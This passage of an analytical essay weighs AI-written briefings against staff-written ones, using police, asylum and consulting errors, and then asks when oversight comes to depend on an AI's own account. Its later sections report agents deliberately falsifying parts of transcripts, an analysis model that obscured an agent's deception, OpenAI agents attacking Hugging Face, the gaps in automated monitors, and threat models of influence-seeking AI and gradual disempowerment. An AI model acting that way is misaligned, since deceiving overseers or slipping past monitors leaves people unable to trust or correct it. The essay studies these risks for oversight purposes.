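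Cooke attributes the overall slant to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. He found no sign that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers. Almost all the mistakes he lists about Amsterdam made the Maccabi supporters, or the disorder around them, look worse. The force also kept little to check its claims against. It did not record its online meeting with the Dutch police on 1 October. The officer who attended turned handwritten notes into an email and disposed of the notes, so the force's earliest surviving account is a rewritten one.

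The dates matter for anyone who blames AI for the ban. The advisory group settled its advice on 16 October, after two spoken briefings. Cooke watched recordings of both and found that neither contained the false statements he lists from the written report, so the group could not have relied on the invented match that day. Accounts in which Copilot's mistake caused the ban are therefore wrong about the original advice. The match could have had an influence in two lesser ways:

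- The commanders may already have believed in it when they recommended the ban. Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were on their minds by then, although he doesn't establish when the Copilot search took place.
- The group's chair said that it would use the written report for a "wholly fresh consideration" on 24 October, so the false match was part of the evidence for keeping the advice in place.

An officer told the inspectors that the force had also based its main messages to the media on the information in the report.

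The force had a way to catch such errors but didn't use it properly. Police intelligence normally goes through a dedicated unit that validates it, but some of the material in the report had not, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing the report. The most senior level of the force still appears to have approved it. The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January. The interviewee's account of the Copilot search contradicts him. He may not have known, because text copied from Copilot into a police report looks like any other text.

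Cooke stressed that his findings were preliminary and could change with new information. His letter is good evidence about the documents and recordings he reviewed, but weaker evidence about what the Dutch police originally told the force, because the accounts conflict.

### Invented references in other governments' papers

In 2025, Deloitte repaid part of its fee for an Australian government report on welfare compliance. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague who, as far as he knew, had never written it. Deloitte then issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of generative AI. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, after the Cabinet had approved it.

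The US Food and Drug Administration introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff read, summarise and write documents. The following month, some employees told CNN that it had cited studies that didn't exist, which they had noticed by checking its answers.

In a similar case, a British prosecutor cited a non-existent judgment in the High Court, in a dispute over whether to prosecute a boy for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, which again relays the *Guardian*, reports that the reference probably came from an AI-written summary in internet search results. The prosecutor said she had meant a real judgment from 15 years earlier, but two senior judges found this explanation unsatisfactory. The court found that the false citation had not affected the outcome. This was the second such case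 that the Crown Prosecution Service has acknowledged, although its policy requires staff to review whatever AI produces.

### Who caught the errors

| Case | Who found the error | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum summaries, pilot | Technical specialists | They checked every summary. | Before a caseworker used it |
| Asylum summaries, live | Home Office specialists | They checked 203 summaries. | After the rollout, with nearly all summaries going unchecked |
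| Moroccan woman's claim | A judge in a higher court | The claimant appealed twice. | After a refusal and a failed appeal |
| West Midlands Police | The *Sunday Times*, then inspectors | The newspaper obtained the report and called the Dutch police; inspectors collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. | After the advice to exclude supporters |
| Deloitte's Australian report | An academic outside government | He knew his colleague's work. | After publication |
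| Elsa | The agency's own staff | They checked its answers. | During their work |

The pilot was the only case in which every AI-written account was routinely reviewed before anyone used it, and the Home Office dropped that review when it expanded the tool. Individual staff at the US drug agency also caught some errors early by being careful. The other discoveries came late and needed some luck. The *Sunday Times* could read parts of the police report to the Dutch police only because someone had leaked it. The Moroccan woman had to persist after losing once.

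The errors that outsiders found were mostly invented facts and sources. Anyone can check whether a match, a book or a judgment exists. Matthew Lee, a lawyer who keeps a British register of AI errors in legal cases, has 101 entries for confirmed, likely and disputed cases, including false citations. He warns that the true number may be higher because many lower courts don't publish their decisions. Distortions were much harder to find. Cooke could show that the police had exaggerated the events in Amsterdam only because he had access to the force's papers and the Dutch commanders.

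The known cases are therefore a poor guide to which errors are most common, because an invented match is far more likely to reach the newspapers than a missing arrest. In the asylum cases, only Home Office staff have been able to compare the summaries with the transcripts. Under their current marking scheme, even a specialist who notices a missing arrest can't fail the summary for that reason alone.

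## Are AI-written briefings riskier than briefings written by staff?

Inspectors traced only one of the eight errors in the West Midlands Police report to an AI system, Copilot. The other seven would still have reached the safety advisory group if a careful researcher had done Copilot's search by hand. A fair test therefore compares AI-written briefings with what staff write under ordinary conditions, and the result depends on the task. Staff are the greater risk when they have a stake in what they report on, while AI is the greater risk when many offices use similar models or when the reader needs to know something that nobody wrote down.

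### Accuracy under time pressure

Human writers with plenty of time produced more faithful summaries than the models that Liu and colleagues tested, but officials often work in a hurry.

Tuckett's inspection of asylum casework includes an example of hurried work by staff. In August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team re-examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum. It found that 37 of them (79%) rested on insufficient evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The summarising tool could not have caused these errors, because the Home Office did not roll it out until April 2026.

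That figure is a poor guide to asylum decisions in general. Tuckett calls the check "one limited exercise" and doesn't explain how the team chose the 47 cases. The Home Office's routine reviews covered about 3,000 decisions in the year to October 2025 and rated 6% as both unsatisfactory and wrong. A second layer of routine checks, by senior caseworkers, gave 7%. At either rate, the team would have found about three wrong decisions among the 47. The team may have picked unusually poor decisions or applied a stricter standard. The routine reviews rated another 40% of decisions as unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and some of those may have had thin evidence too.

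Caseworkers did some of this work with AI. Of the 252 who answered the inspectors' survey, 95 had used the Home Office's AI search tool for country information.

The sample also concerns decisions, not summaries, and much of the trouble began in the interviews. About four in five caseworkers thought the two hours allowed for an interview was too short (the Home Office says interviews can now last up to three). In some of the files the inspectors read, interviewers had asked claimants to keep their answers short. If the fictional claimant never got to describe her second arrest, it isn't in the transcript, and neither a caseworker nor a model can put it in a summary. The sample is strong evidence against assuming that staff are reliable, but it doesn't show that AI would have done better with the same interviews.

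### An official who wants a bigger budget

The best argument that staff are the greater risk is that they may want a different decision from the one the decision-maker would prefer. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. They showed that the adviser can credibly pass on only coarse information, even if both sides are perfectly rational.

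In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) works through the simplest version, in which a manager wants more investment than the shareholders do. The same mathematics applies to a minister and an official. Suppose a department needs an amount *m* between £0 and £100 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the official knows *m*. The minister wants to grant exactly *m*, and the official wants *m* + *b*, where *b* is £10 million. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount it wants.

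The minister can't rely on the official to give an honest figure in this situation. If the minister believed whatever he was told, the official would add £10 million. The minister would learn to subtract £10 million, so the official would add £20 million, and so on. The two can instead settle on a few vague messages, each covering a range of figures. The minister grants the midpoint of the range he is told. When the true figure is on the border between two ranges, the official must be equally happy with either grant, or he would move the border. Each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

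With a bias of £10 million, the ranges can be £0–30 million and £30–100 million. The official reports a "low" need and gets £15 million, or a "high" need and gets £65 million. At a true need of £30 million he wants £40 million, which is £25 million away from both grants, so he gains nothing by misreporting. But he reports "high" whether his department needs £35 million or £95 million.

The table shows the best the two can do for different biases. The typical error is the square root of the minister's average loss in Jiang's formula.

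| Official's bias | Different messages | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 5 | £8 million |
| £5 million | 3 | £13 million |
| £10 million | 2 | £18 million |
| £25 million or more | 1 | £29 million |

If an official wants only £2 million too much, the minister's typical error is four times that amount, because neither of them can make an exact figure believable. Once this bias reaches a quarter of the whole range, the minister learns nothing from the official. The official loses too, because the minister's grants are right on average and the vagueness only makes them less accurate.

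An AI system has no department to enlarge. If it could read the accounts and report a need of £62 million with a typical error of £10 million, it would serve the minister better than an official with a £5 million bias. But the accounts would have to come from a source other than the official. A model that summarised the presentation to Wells Fargo's risk committee would have repeated its misleading figure of 230 dismissals.

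The theorem is sound. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one. But the theorem assumes conditions harsher than those in most offices: the adviser faces no penalty for lying, and nobody can verify the message. Jiang contrasts this with disclosures that outsiders can partly check, which call for a different model. Real officials work with auditors and colleagues who know the figures, and they have to brief the same minister repeatedly. The result applies best to statements that nobody can check, such as an official's judgement that a project is "broadly on track".

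### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Staff can also slant a briefing when they have no view of their own to promote. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how a boss can cause this by rewarding good work. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants an employee to work on estimating some number, and he has a rough estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, he can judge her effort only by how close her estimate comes to his. This encourages her to work, but also to find out what he thinks.

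Suppose a minister expects a backlog to take 12 months to clear, and an analyst estimates 20. If she reports 20 and he gives both estimates equal weight, he will plan for 16 months. But she has heard about his estimate, so she reports the midpoint, 16. He averages that with his own 12 and plans for 14. He believes he has combined two independent estimates, but his own accounts for three-quarters of the result.

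Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide his opinion until the report is in, but real bosses with yes men usually make their views obvious. The post suggests that a boss wants his own superiors to see that his staff agree with him. That is speculation, but if it is right, the problem is worse than in the model, because the boss doesn't want to fix it.

### A model with no career to protect

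A language model has no promotion to gain, but preference training, which moves it towards the answers that people rate highly, gives it something similar to a reason to tell a minister what he wants to hear. Okumura recounts a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to prefer answers that match their expectations to answers that are accurate, and that models may pick up this preference. Researchers call the resulting flattery *sycophancy*. The mechanism closely resembles Prendergast's, because a rater who can't check whether an answer is true can only compare it with his own opinion.

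In Okumura's experiment, models dropped their warnings about weak evidence when a manager asked for advice, but this depended heavily on the wording of the request. One of the six practical requests was an open question about how the manager should judge the case of a firm that had adopted AI. The four models named a specific flaw in the evidence in 34 of 40 answers to that request. The other five requests assumed that the manager would act, for instance by asking for help in presenting a proposal at a management meeting, and the models named a flaw in 1 of 200 answers.

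This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Okumura noticed the difference between the open request and the others only after seeing the results, and the single open request may have been unusual in other ways. None of the requests tested whether models agree with a user's stated opinion. No staff did the same task, and an official whose minister asks for help with a pitch would probably leave out the weaknesses too. Still, 1 in 200 is very low for models that can easily identify the flaws, and managers do ask for this kind of help. This result and the silent inversions that Zahraei and colleagues found on sensitive topics are together enough to reject the idea that a model writes without a slant because it has no career.

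The two kinds of slant need different precautions. A minister usually knows that an official wants a bigger budget, so he can allow for it, but he can't allow for the slant in an AI-written briefing if he has never seen the prompt. Anyone who has the prompt can reword it neutrally, run it again and compare the two briefings within minutes, whereas an official can't forget who asked for the briefing and write it again.

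Briefings are riskiest when staff with an interest in the decision use AI to write them. An official who wants more funding can ask a model for the strongest case for it, and the minister then receives a fluent text that looks as if nobody in particular wrote it.

### Five offices that miss the same fault

The best argument that AI is the greater risk concerns correlated error. An organisation can survive unreliable reporters if they fail at different times, but a shared model can make them all fail together. Suppose five offices examine the same faulty product, and each has a 20% chance of missing the fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

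0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Now suppose that all five use the same AI system, and that half of each office's misses come from a blind spot in it. The blind spot hides 10% of faults from everybody. The offices miss the remaining faults independently, each with a probability of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%, which keeps the total for each office at 20%. The chance that all five miss a fault is then

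0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 10%

Each office is exactly as accurate as before, so a test of any one of them would show no change. But faults that nobody notices are about 300 times as common, and adding a sixth office would hardly help.

Buying different models for different offices gives only limited protection, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models made fewer mistakes but had a larger proportion of them in common, even when they came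 from different companies.

These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance, and Kim and colleagues did not test people. The percentages also apply only to cases where both models are wrong. They don't measure how often that happens, so they can't replace the "half" in the example.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer. It measured the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. For errors of equal size with correlation *ρ*, averaging three forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

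(1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3

With a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, averaging all three forecasts removes only 15% of the squared error. Averaging forecasts from three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some sets of questions contain more surprising events than others, and a surprise makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

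People's mistakes aren't independent either, so the 0.03% in the example is too low for staff. The next table keeps each office's miss rate at 20% and assumes that all correlation comes from a shared blind spot.

| Correlation between two offices' misses | Chance that all five miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.0% |
| 0.44 (half of misses shared) | 10% |
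| 0.77 | 16% |

Correlations between forecasts may not carry over to missed faults, but as a rough guide, offices relying on AI would all miss the same fault two to seven times as often as offices relying on staff, which is bad but far less than 300 times. A more accurate AI system could make up for this. With a correlation of 0.77, it would have to miss about 6% of faults instead of 20% to match the 4.8% of faults that five staffed offices would all miss.

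Staff offices can also lose their advantage. If five analysts all know what the minister thinks and shade their reports towards it, they will all tend to miss the places where he is wrong.

Correlated error matters less when each office handles different cases, because no second office would have caught the first one's mistake. But it can cause a different harm when every office decides against the same kind of person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject, so the simulation doesn't show how many the models excluded unfairly.

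### Asking the author a question

Suppose the caseworker's manager reads the summary of a claimant's interview and wants to know whether the claimant seemed sure that the men who arrested her were police. If the caseworker conducted the interview, the manager can ask the caseworker, who may remember a long pause or a glance at the interpreter that nobody typed into the transcript. A model can only draw on the transcript, however many questions the manager asks. Asylum caseworkers often have this advantage. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often has the interviewer decide the claim.

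The advantage doesn't last, because caseworkers typically left after about 11 months, and in the year to May 2025 their annual departure rate was 42%. Memory is unreliable even among staff who stay. The airline pilots in the automation experiment said they remembered instrument readings that had never appeared, and the officer who met the Dutch police had disposed of his notes.

A model is better at answering questions from the record. It can search 50 pages for every mention of an arrest in seconds, at any hour, and the manager needn't worry about seeming to distrust a colleague. Follow-up questions can recover warnings that the first answer omitted. Okumura replied to each piece of practical advice with one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships. Of the answers that had named no specific flaw, GPT 5.5 corrected all 52, Claude Opus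 4.7 49 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40 of 56.

That sentence hints at the problem without naming the flaw. A manager who asked "Are you sure?" might get a different result. The experiment also used only cases where doubt was justified, so it can't show whether the same question would make models back away from correct conclusions.

Finding out why something is missing is harder. If the manager asks the caseworker why she left out the 2023 arrest, she may know that she ran out of time, although she may also invent a better excuse. If he asks a model, it generates a plausible explanation word by word from the text available to it, just as it generated the summary. That explanation isn't a record of what caused the omission. He would learn more by asking the model to list every arrest in the transcript, with page numbers, and then checking those pages.

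### Accountability, cost and speed

A minister can discipline an official who misleads them, and Parliament can call that official to give evidence. Nobody can do either to a model, so a person has to answer for what it writes. In practice, staff are often less accountable than these powers suggest. Tuckett's inspectors struggled to establish who was responsible for the quality of asylum decisions. After the Home Office changed its computer system, it could no longer tell decision-making units how appeals had ended, so a caseworker might never learn that a judge had overturned their decision.

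Stricter accountability can also make staff less candid. In Prendergast's model, employees feel pressure to conform because their rewards depend on the boss's assessment. A firm may do better without such incentives because employees then have less reason to hide what they think. If a minister punishes staff for every briefing that surprises him, they will soon stop telling him things he doesn't expect.

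An organisation can reconstruct an AI-written summary more easily than a person's reasoning if it keeps the prompt, the model version and the source record. It can then run the same transcript again and check whether the summary omits the second arrest every time. People leave less complete records. Of the 102 asylum files the inspectors examined, 11 had gone through a streamlined process, often without a note explaining the decision (the Home Office says the reasons were elsewhere in its system). But outsiders can't make these checks without access to the records, and the Home Office hasn't published its prompt.

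A model is much faster than staff if nobody has to check its work. Based on times in the asylum pilot, a specialist who checked a summary by reviewing the whole transcript at a caseworker's unaided pace would spend about three times as long as the summary saved. Page references would make the check faster, but they help more with finding false statements than omissions. Much of the saving therefore depends on not checking every summary in full.

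Fast human work can also create extra work that is easy to overlook. The Home Office cut its backlog of undecided asylum claims by 40% between the end of 2023 and October 2025, partly by recruiting quickly and limiting the length of interviews. From October 2024 to June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews needed another one, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit. Some of these further interviews were needed only because the first had run out of time, but up to three-quarters of the repeat interviews in February 2025 were due to poor interviewing. A comparison that counts the work of checking AI should also count this repeated work.

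### Which tasks suit which author

| Task | Greater risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining a long transcript for someone who will read it anyway | Neither, by much | The reader will see most mistakes, and a rushed colleague makes them too. |
| Reporting on a unit's own performance | Staff from that unit | They know what they would like the reader to decide. AI helps only if it has records that the unit didn't select. |
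| Advising whether a programme works | AI, if the request assumes that it does | Models rarely mention weak evidence when a manager asks for help with a proposal. |
| Summarising testimony about a sensitive subject | AI | A model may soften or reverse a claim that conflicts with its training. |
| Looking for the same fault from several offices | AI, if the offices use similar models | They are more likely to miss it together. |
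| Describing a visit, a meeting or a witness | AI | It has only the notes, while the person who was there can add to them. |

For the most important risks, an organisation may do best by having AI write some briefings and staff write others. If four of the five offices used AI and their mistakes had a correlation of 0.77, and the fifth relied on staff whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's, all five would miss a fault about 3% of the time. That compares with 16% for five AI offices and 4.8% for five staffed offices with a correlation of 0.2. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because models learn from what people write, so their mistakes are unlikely to be completely unrelated to those of staff. The benefit would disappear if the fifth office read the other four offices' summaries first.

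## When does overseeing an organisation become overseeing its AI's account of it?

If four offices use AI to write their briefings and a fifth has staff write them, the fifth is a useful check on the others only while its staff can still find out the facts for themselves. An organisation can lose that ability gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. Overseeing an organisation becomes overseeing its AI's account of it when every source of facts the overseer can realistically use depends on the same AI system. This can happen in four steps, each removing a different kind of independent access.

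Companies that develop AI are a good test case because they use it so heavily. One example is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A study it published, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Suppose a director of such a company asks how often its agents exceeded their instructions last month.

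### AI drafts the reports

When an engineer reads the logs and writes the report, she knows more than she writes down, so the director can ask her about the borderline cases she left out. If a model drafts the report and the engineer only approves it, the logs still exist, but the director can no longer question someone who read them to write the report.

An outsider could test for this by asking whoever signed the report for a few relevant facts that aren't in it. The signer will know some of them if they have read the logs, and otherwise will have to go back to the model for every one.

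Lack of time makes this step likely. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have turned instead to "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what the agents are doing. Managers never read everything their staff wrote either, but the staff knew what they had written and could tell the manager which parts mattered.

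### AI writes the records

The next step is for agents to write the notes and messages that describe their own work. A bank's computer automatically records each payment it processes, but an agent's note that "all tests passed" is a claim about its work. If that claim is false, a summary that repeats it faithfully will be false too.

The director now loses access to any record that the agent didn't write. An outsider could check whether this has happened by picking a few statements from the report and asking for other evidence, such as the test program's output or a letter from a customer. If the company can produce only more of the agent's text, the director has lost that access.

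Anthropic's index of its own research shows how hard it is to interpret a figure when AI is involved in both the work being measured and the measurement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that divided this kind of work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 no person is involved.

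Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's own models did the rating, using internal work records that included Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

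The index is a count of labels, so it can go wrong in the same way as the bank's count of complaints. Because the February figure is low, the model can have wrongly labelled at most about 1% of that month's work as led by Claude. If the same model rated both months with the same instructions, false alarms at that rate would account for less than one percentage point of the 26%.

That argument assumes the records didn't change between the two months. Wilmers and colleagues describe agents that take part in Slack chats. If agents wrote more of the messages in August, and described their own part generously, the index would have risen even if people were doing as much of the work as before. This is speculation, but someone who has only the index can't rule it out. Anthropic's motives don't settle the matter either, because a high figure makes its product look impressive and its research look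 more dangerous.

The main outside checks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Part of the report's evidence was a survey of how people used Anthropic's models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An index based on work records may therefore be an improvement, even with a model doing the rating.

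In November METR published a further review, based on internal data and interviews with Anthropic's researchers. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This fits the trend in the index but doesn't confirm the 26%, because it measures the speed of development rather than the share of work that Claude leads. Anthropic redacted much of the review. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators lasting access so that they can verify figures like those in the index.

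### AI checks the drafts and answers the questions

A director who doubts a report can ask more questions or have someone else check it. If a model does the checking and writes the answers, she loses the second opinion of a person who looked at the evidence separately. An outsider can ask how many of the total items people read and how often they overruled the model. If they never overruled it, the model may be excellent, or they may not be checking its work.

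Anthropic has published figures on how much of its AI agents' work people read. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One automatic monitor examines every action before it happens, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person, as Mint reports.

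Business Today adds that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. The weekly total must therefore be between 50 and 100 million transcripts, and people see about one in every one to two million through this channel. The 50 they see should be the most serious, so reading them is a sensible use of time. But any kind of misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect will be missing from all 50.

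Outside investigators also have too few people to read all the material. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

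The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens each. If they averaged only two million, they contained about two billion words in total, which would take one person 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

The investigators therefore used AI agents for most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and often managed further agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but METR says they had to defer substantially to the agents.

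Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had plainly acted deceptively. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it replied that the first account may have been too harsh.

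That second check could easily share the first one's bias. The model doing the analysis was also under investigation, since it ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

AI lets overseers read far more than they otherwise could, which is the obvious defence of this method. METR says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and the arithmetic supports this. The investigators also kept some independent access. They spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, checked their reconstructed timeline against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved, and asked for more complete data after finding gaps.

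AI widens oversight when it covers material that would otherwise go unread and people can still compare some of its findings with the originals. Oversight narrows if people stop opening material they would otherwise have read, as many participants in the video experiment did once they had an assistant.

### The people who knew the work leave

The last form of independent access is the knowledge of experienced staff. An engineer who spent years reading logs by hand may notice that three incidents in a month is implausibly few. The company loses that safeguard if she leaves or stops reading logs herself.

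Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Neither finding shows that anyone has lost a skill, and good judgement helps people spot a bad report. The risk is that skills will be lost later, because junior staff learn partly by doing the work that agents now do. A company that trains fewer junior staff may not notice the shortage of skills until its senior engineers leave.

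An outsider could ask the company to rebuild one number in the report from the raw records, without AI, and time the work. If it takes much longer every year, or nobody knows where to start, the expertise is disappearing. Expertise can also disappear without AI where staff turnover is high, as it is among asylum caseworkers. Losing expertise is the hardest step to reverse, because a company can stop using AI to draft its reports within a week but may need years to replace an experienced engineer.

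### What Christiano and Kulveit fear

Two well-known arguments extend this worry from single organisations to society. Both are about what could happen, so they are weaker evidence than documented cases.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two kinds of failure, the first of which he summarised as "you get what you measure". Machine learning improves by trial and error, which works best for goals that people can measure easily and soon. It is therefore better suited to persuading someone than to helping them find out what is true, and to reducing reported crime than to preventing crime. People would use the measurable goals as stand-ins for what they want, and the two would gradually diverge. Police forces might eventually create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Advisers might manipulate investors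 into believing that their money has had an effect.

Christiano thinks people would notice the early cases and improve the measures. But as the system became more complex, improving them would also require automated trial and error, which would itself need a measurable goal. He thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. His argument resembles Power's complaint that organisations learn to satisfy the audit. This can happen without AI, as when staff at Wells Fargo's branches met sales targets dishonestly.

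The other failure Christiano describes involves AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because good performance is a way to get it. It would make itself useful and look harmless. People could detect it only while they understood the situation better than it did. If they automated the detection, training would also favour influence-seeking in the detector.

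He finds it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, but says he doesn't know how often it would. One reason he gives for optimism is that training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system is hostile and no single breakthrough occurs. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to take part in them. As AI replaces those people, humans lose influence, and current incentives are enough to drive the process. Within a single organisation, fewer people would be able to object. A ministry that needs thousands of caseworkers employs thousands of people who might refuse an order or leak a document,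 as somebody did with the West Midlands Police report.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption weakens a prediction about the whole of society, but it matters less for a single company or ministry, which could take all four steps with existing AI systems.

### Three causes of a false good report

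Suppose the director reads in the report that agents exceeded their instructions three times last month, when the true number was 40. The error could have at least three causes, and each would produce a different pattern of mistakes.

| Cause | What happened | Where the mistakes should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The model overlooked or misread 37 incidents. | In long or unusual logs, whoever is asking. Some reports should look worse than the truth. |
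| Training that rewards pleasing reports | The model had learned sycophancy from people's ratings. | Wherever the request suggests what the reader hopes to hear. A director who seemed to expect trouble might get too much of it. |
| Intent to mislead | The AI system has a goal, and the truth would get in its way. | In facts that might lead people to restrict the system, and less often where it expects a check. |

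There is some evidence of the last of these. METR found that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in tests that were easy to recognise as tests.

The director can't tell from the report which of the three causes is responsible, because all of them can produce the same sentence. Their patterns of error can also overlap. Repeated summarising loses caveats faster than other facts, so ordinary error can also make a report too optimistic, and a system that intended to mislead would have reason to make its mistakes look random. The account that failed to make an agent's deception clear could have had any of the three causes, though METR had no specific evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose.

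The right fix depends on why the AI's account is misleading. Clearer instructions may reduce ordinary error, and different training may reduce a tendency to tell readers what they want to hear. But Christiano warns that training a system that intends to mislead could just teach it to look honest.

For deciding how far to trust the report, the director needs a different number. Let *b* be the chance of a serious problem before she reads anything, and *q* the chance that the report looks good when there is one. If the report always looks good when all is well, then

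Chance of a problem after a good report = b × q ÷ (b × q + 1 − b)

Suppose *b* is 10%. If *q* is 20%, meaning that bad news is missing from a fifth of the reports that should contain it, a good report lowers the chance of a problem to 2.2%. If *q* is 90%, a good report lowers the chance only to 9.1%, so she learns very little from it.

To estimate *q*, she needs cases in which she learned of a problem some other way and can check what the report had said, rather than more good reports. An overseer without independent access never gets such cases. She may read every report carefully and ask good questions, and still have no idea how reliable the answers are.

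### When events and rivals correct the record

Events can supply those cases, since a false report doesn't change what happened. Silicon Valley Bank's good ratings did not stop its depositors from withdrawing their money. Events are most useful for this when a failure is large, comes soon and is visible to people outside the organisation. An attack on another company, for example, can leave traces in the victim's records.

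Many failures develop slowly or are easy to miss. Wells Fargo kept its sales goals in place for years, even though customers could see the unwanted accounts. In Christiano's scenario, the measures of the outcome are also distorted. If the police suppress complaints, for example, a fall in complaints is not evidence of better policing.

Rival sources can help sooner if they don't get their facts from the same AI system. An academic exposed the false references in Deloitte's Australian report because he knew a colleague's work. Comparing two newspapers won't reveal errors in a company's AI-written statement if both papers relied on it.

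AI developers have few independent rivals of this kind. ETV Bharat points out that most details about their technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves. METR is independent in that it takes no payment for its investigations, though it accepts free use of the models. But it investigates at a company's invitation, and the company can redact what METR publishes. While writing the Hugging Face report, its investigators knew that they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR says that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings. The concern is reasonable, because in Adams and Ferreira's model a chief executive tells a strict board less, and a company that can choose whether to admit an investigator could easily tell a strict investigator less too.

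## Which designs keep readers connected to the source material?

Outside investigators such as METR visit a company occasionally and need its permission, but a director reads the company's reports every month. She needs a routine way to check them against the source material, and a report's layout can provide one. The table lists five such designs.

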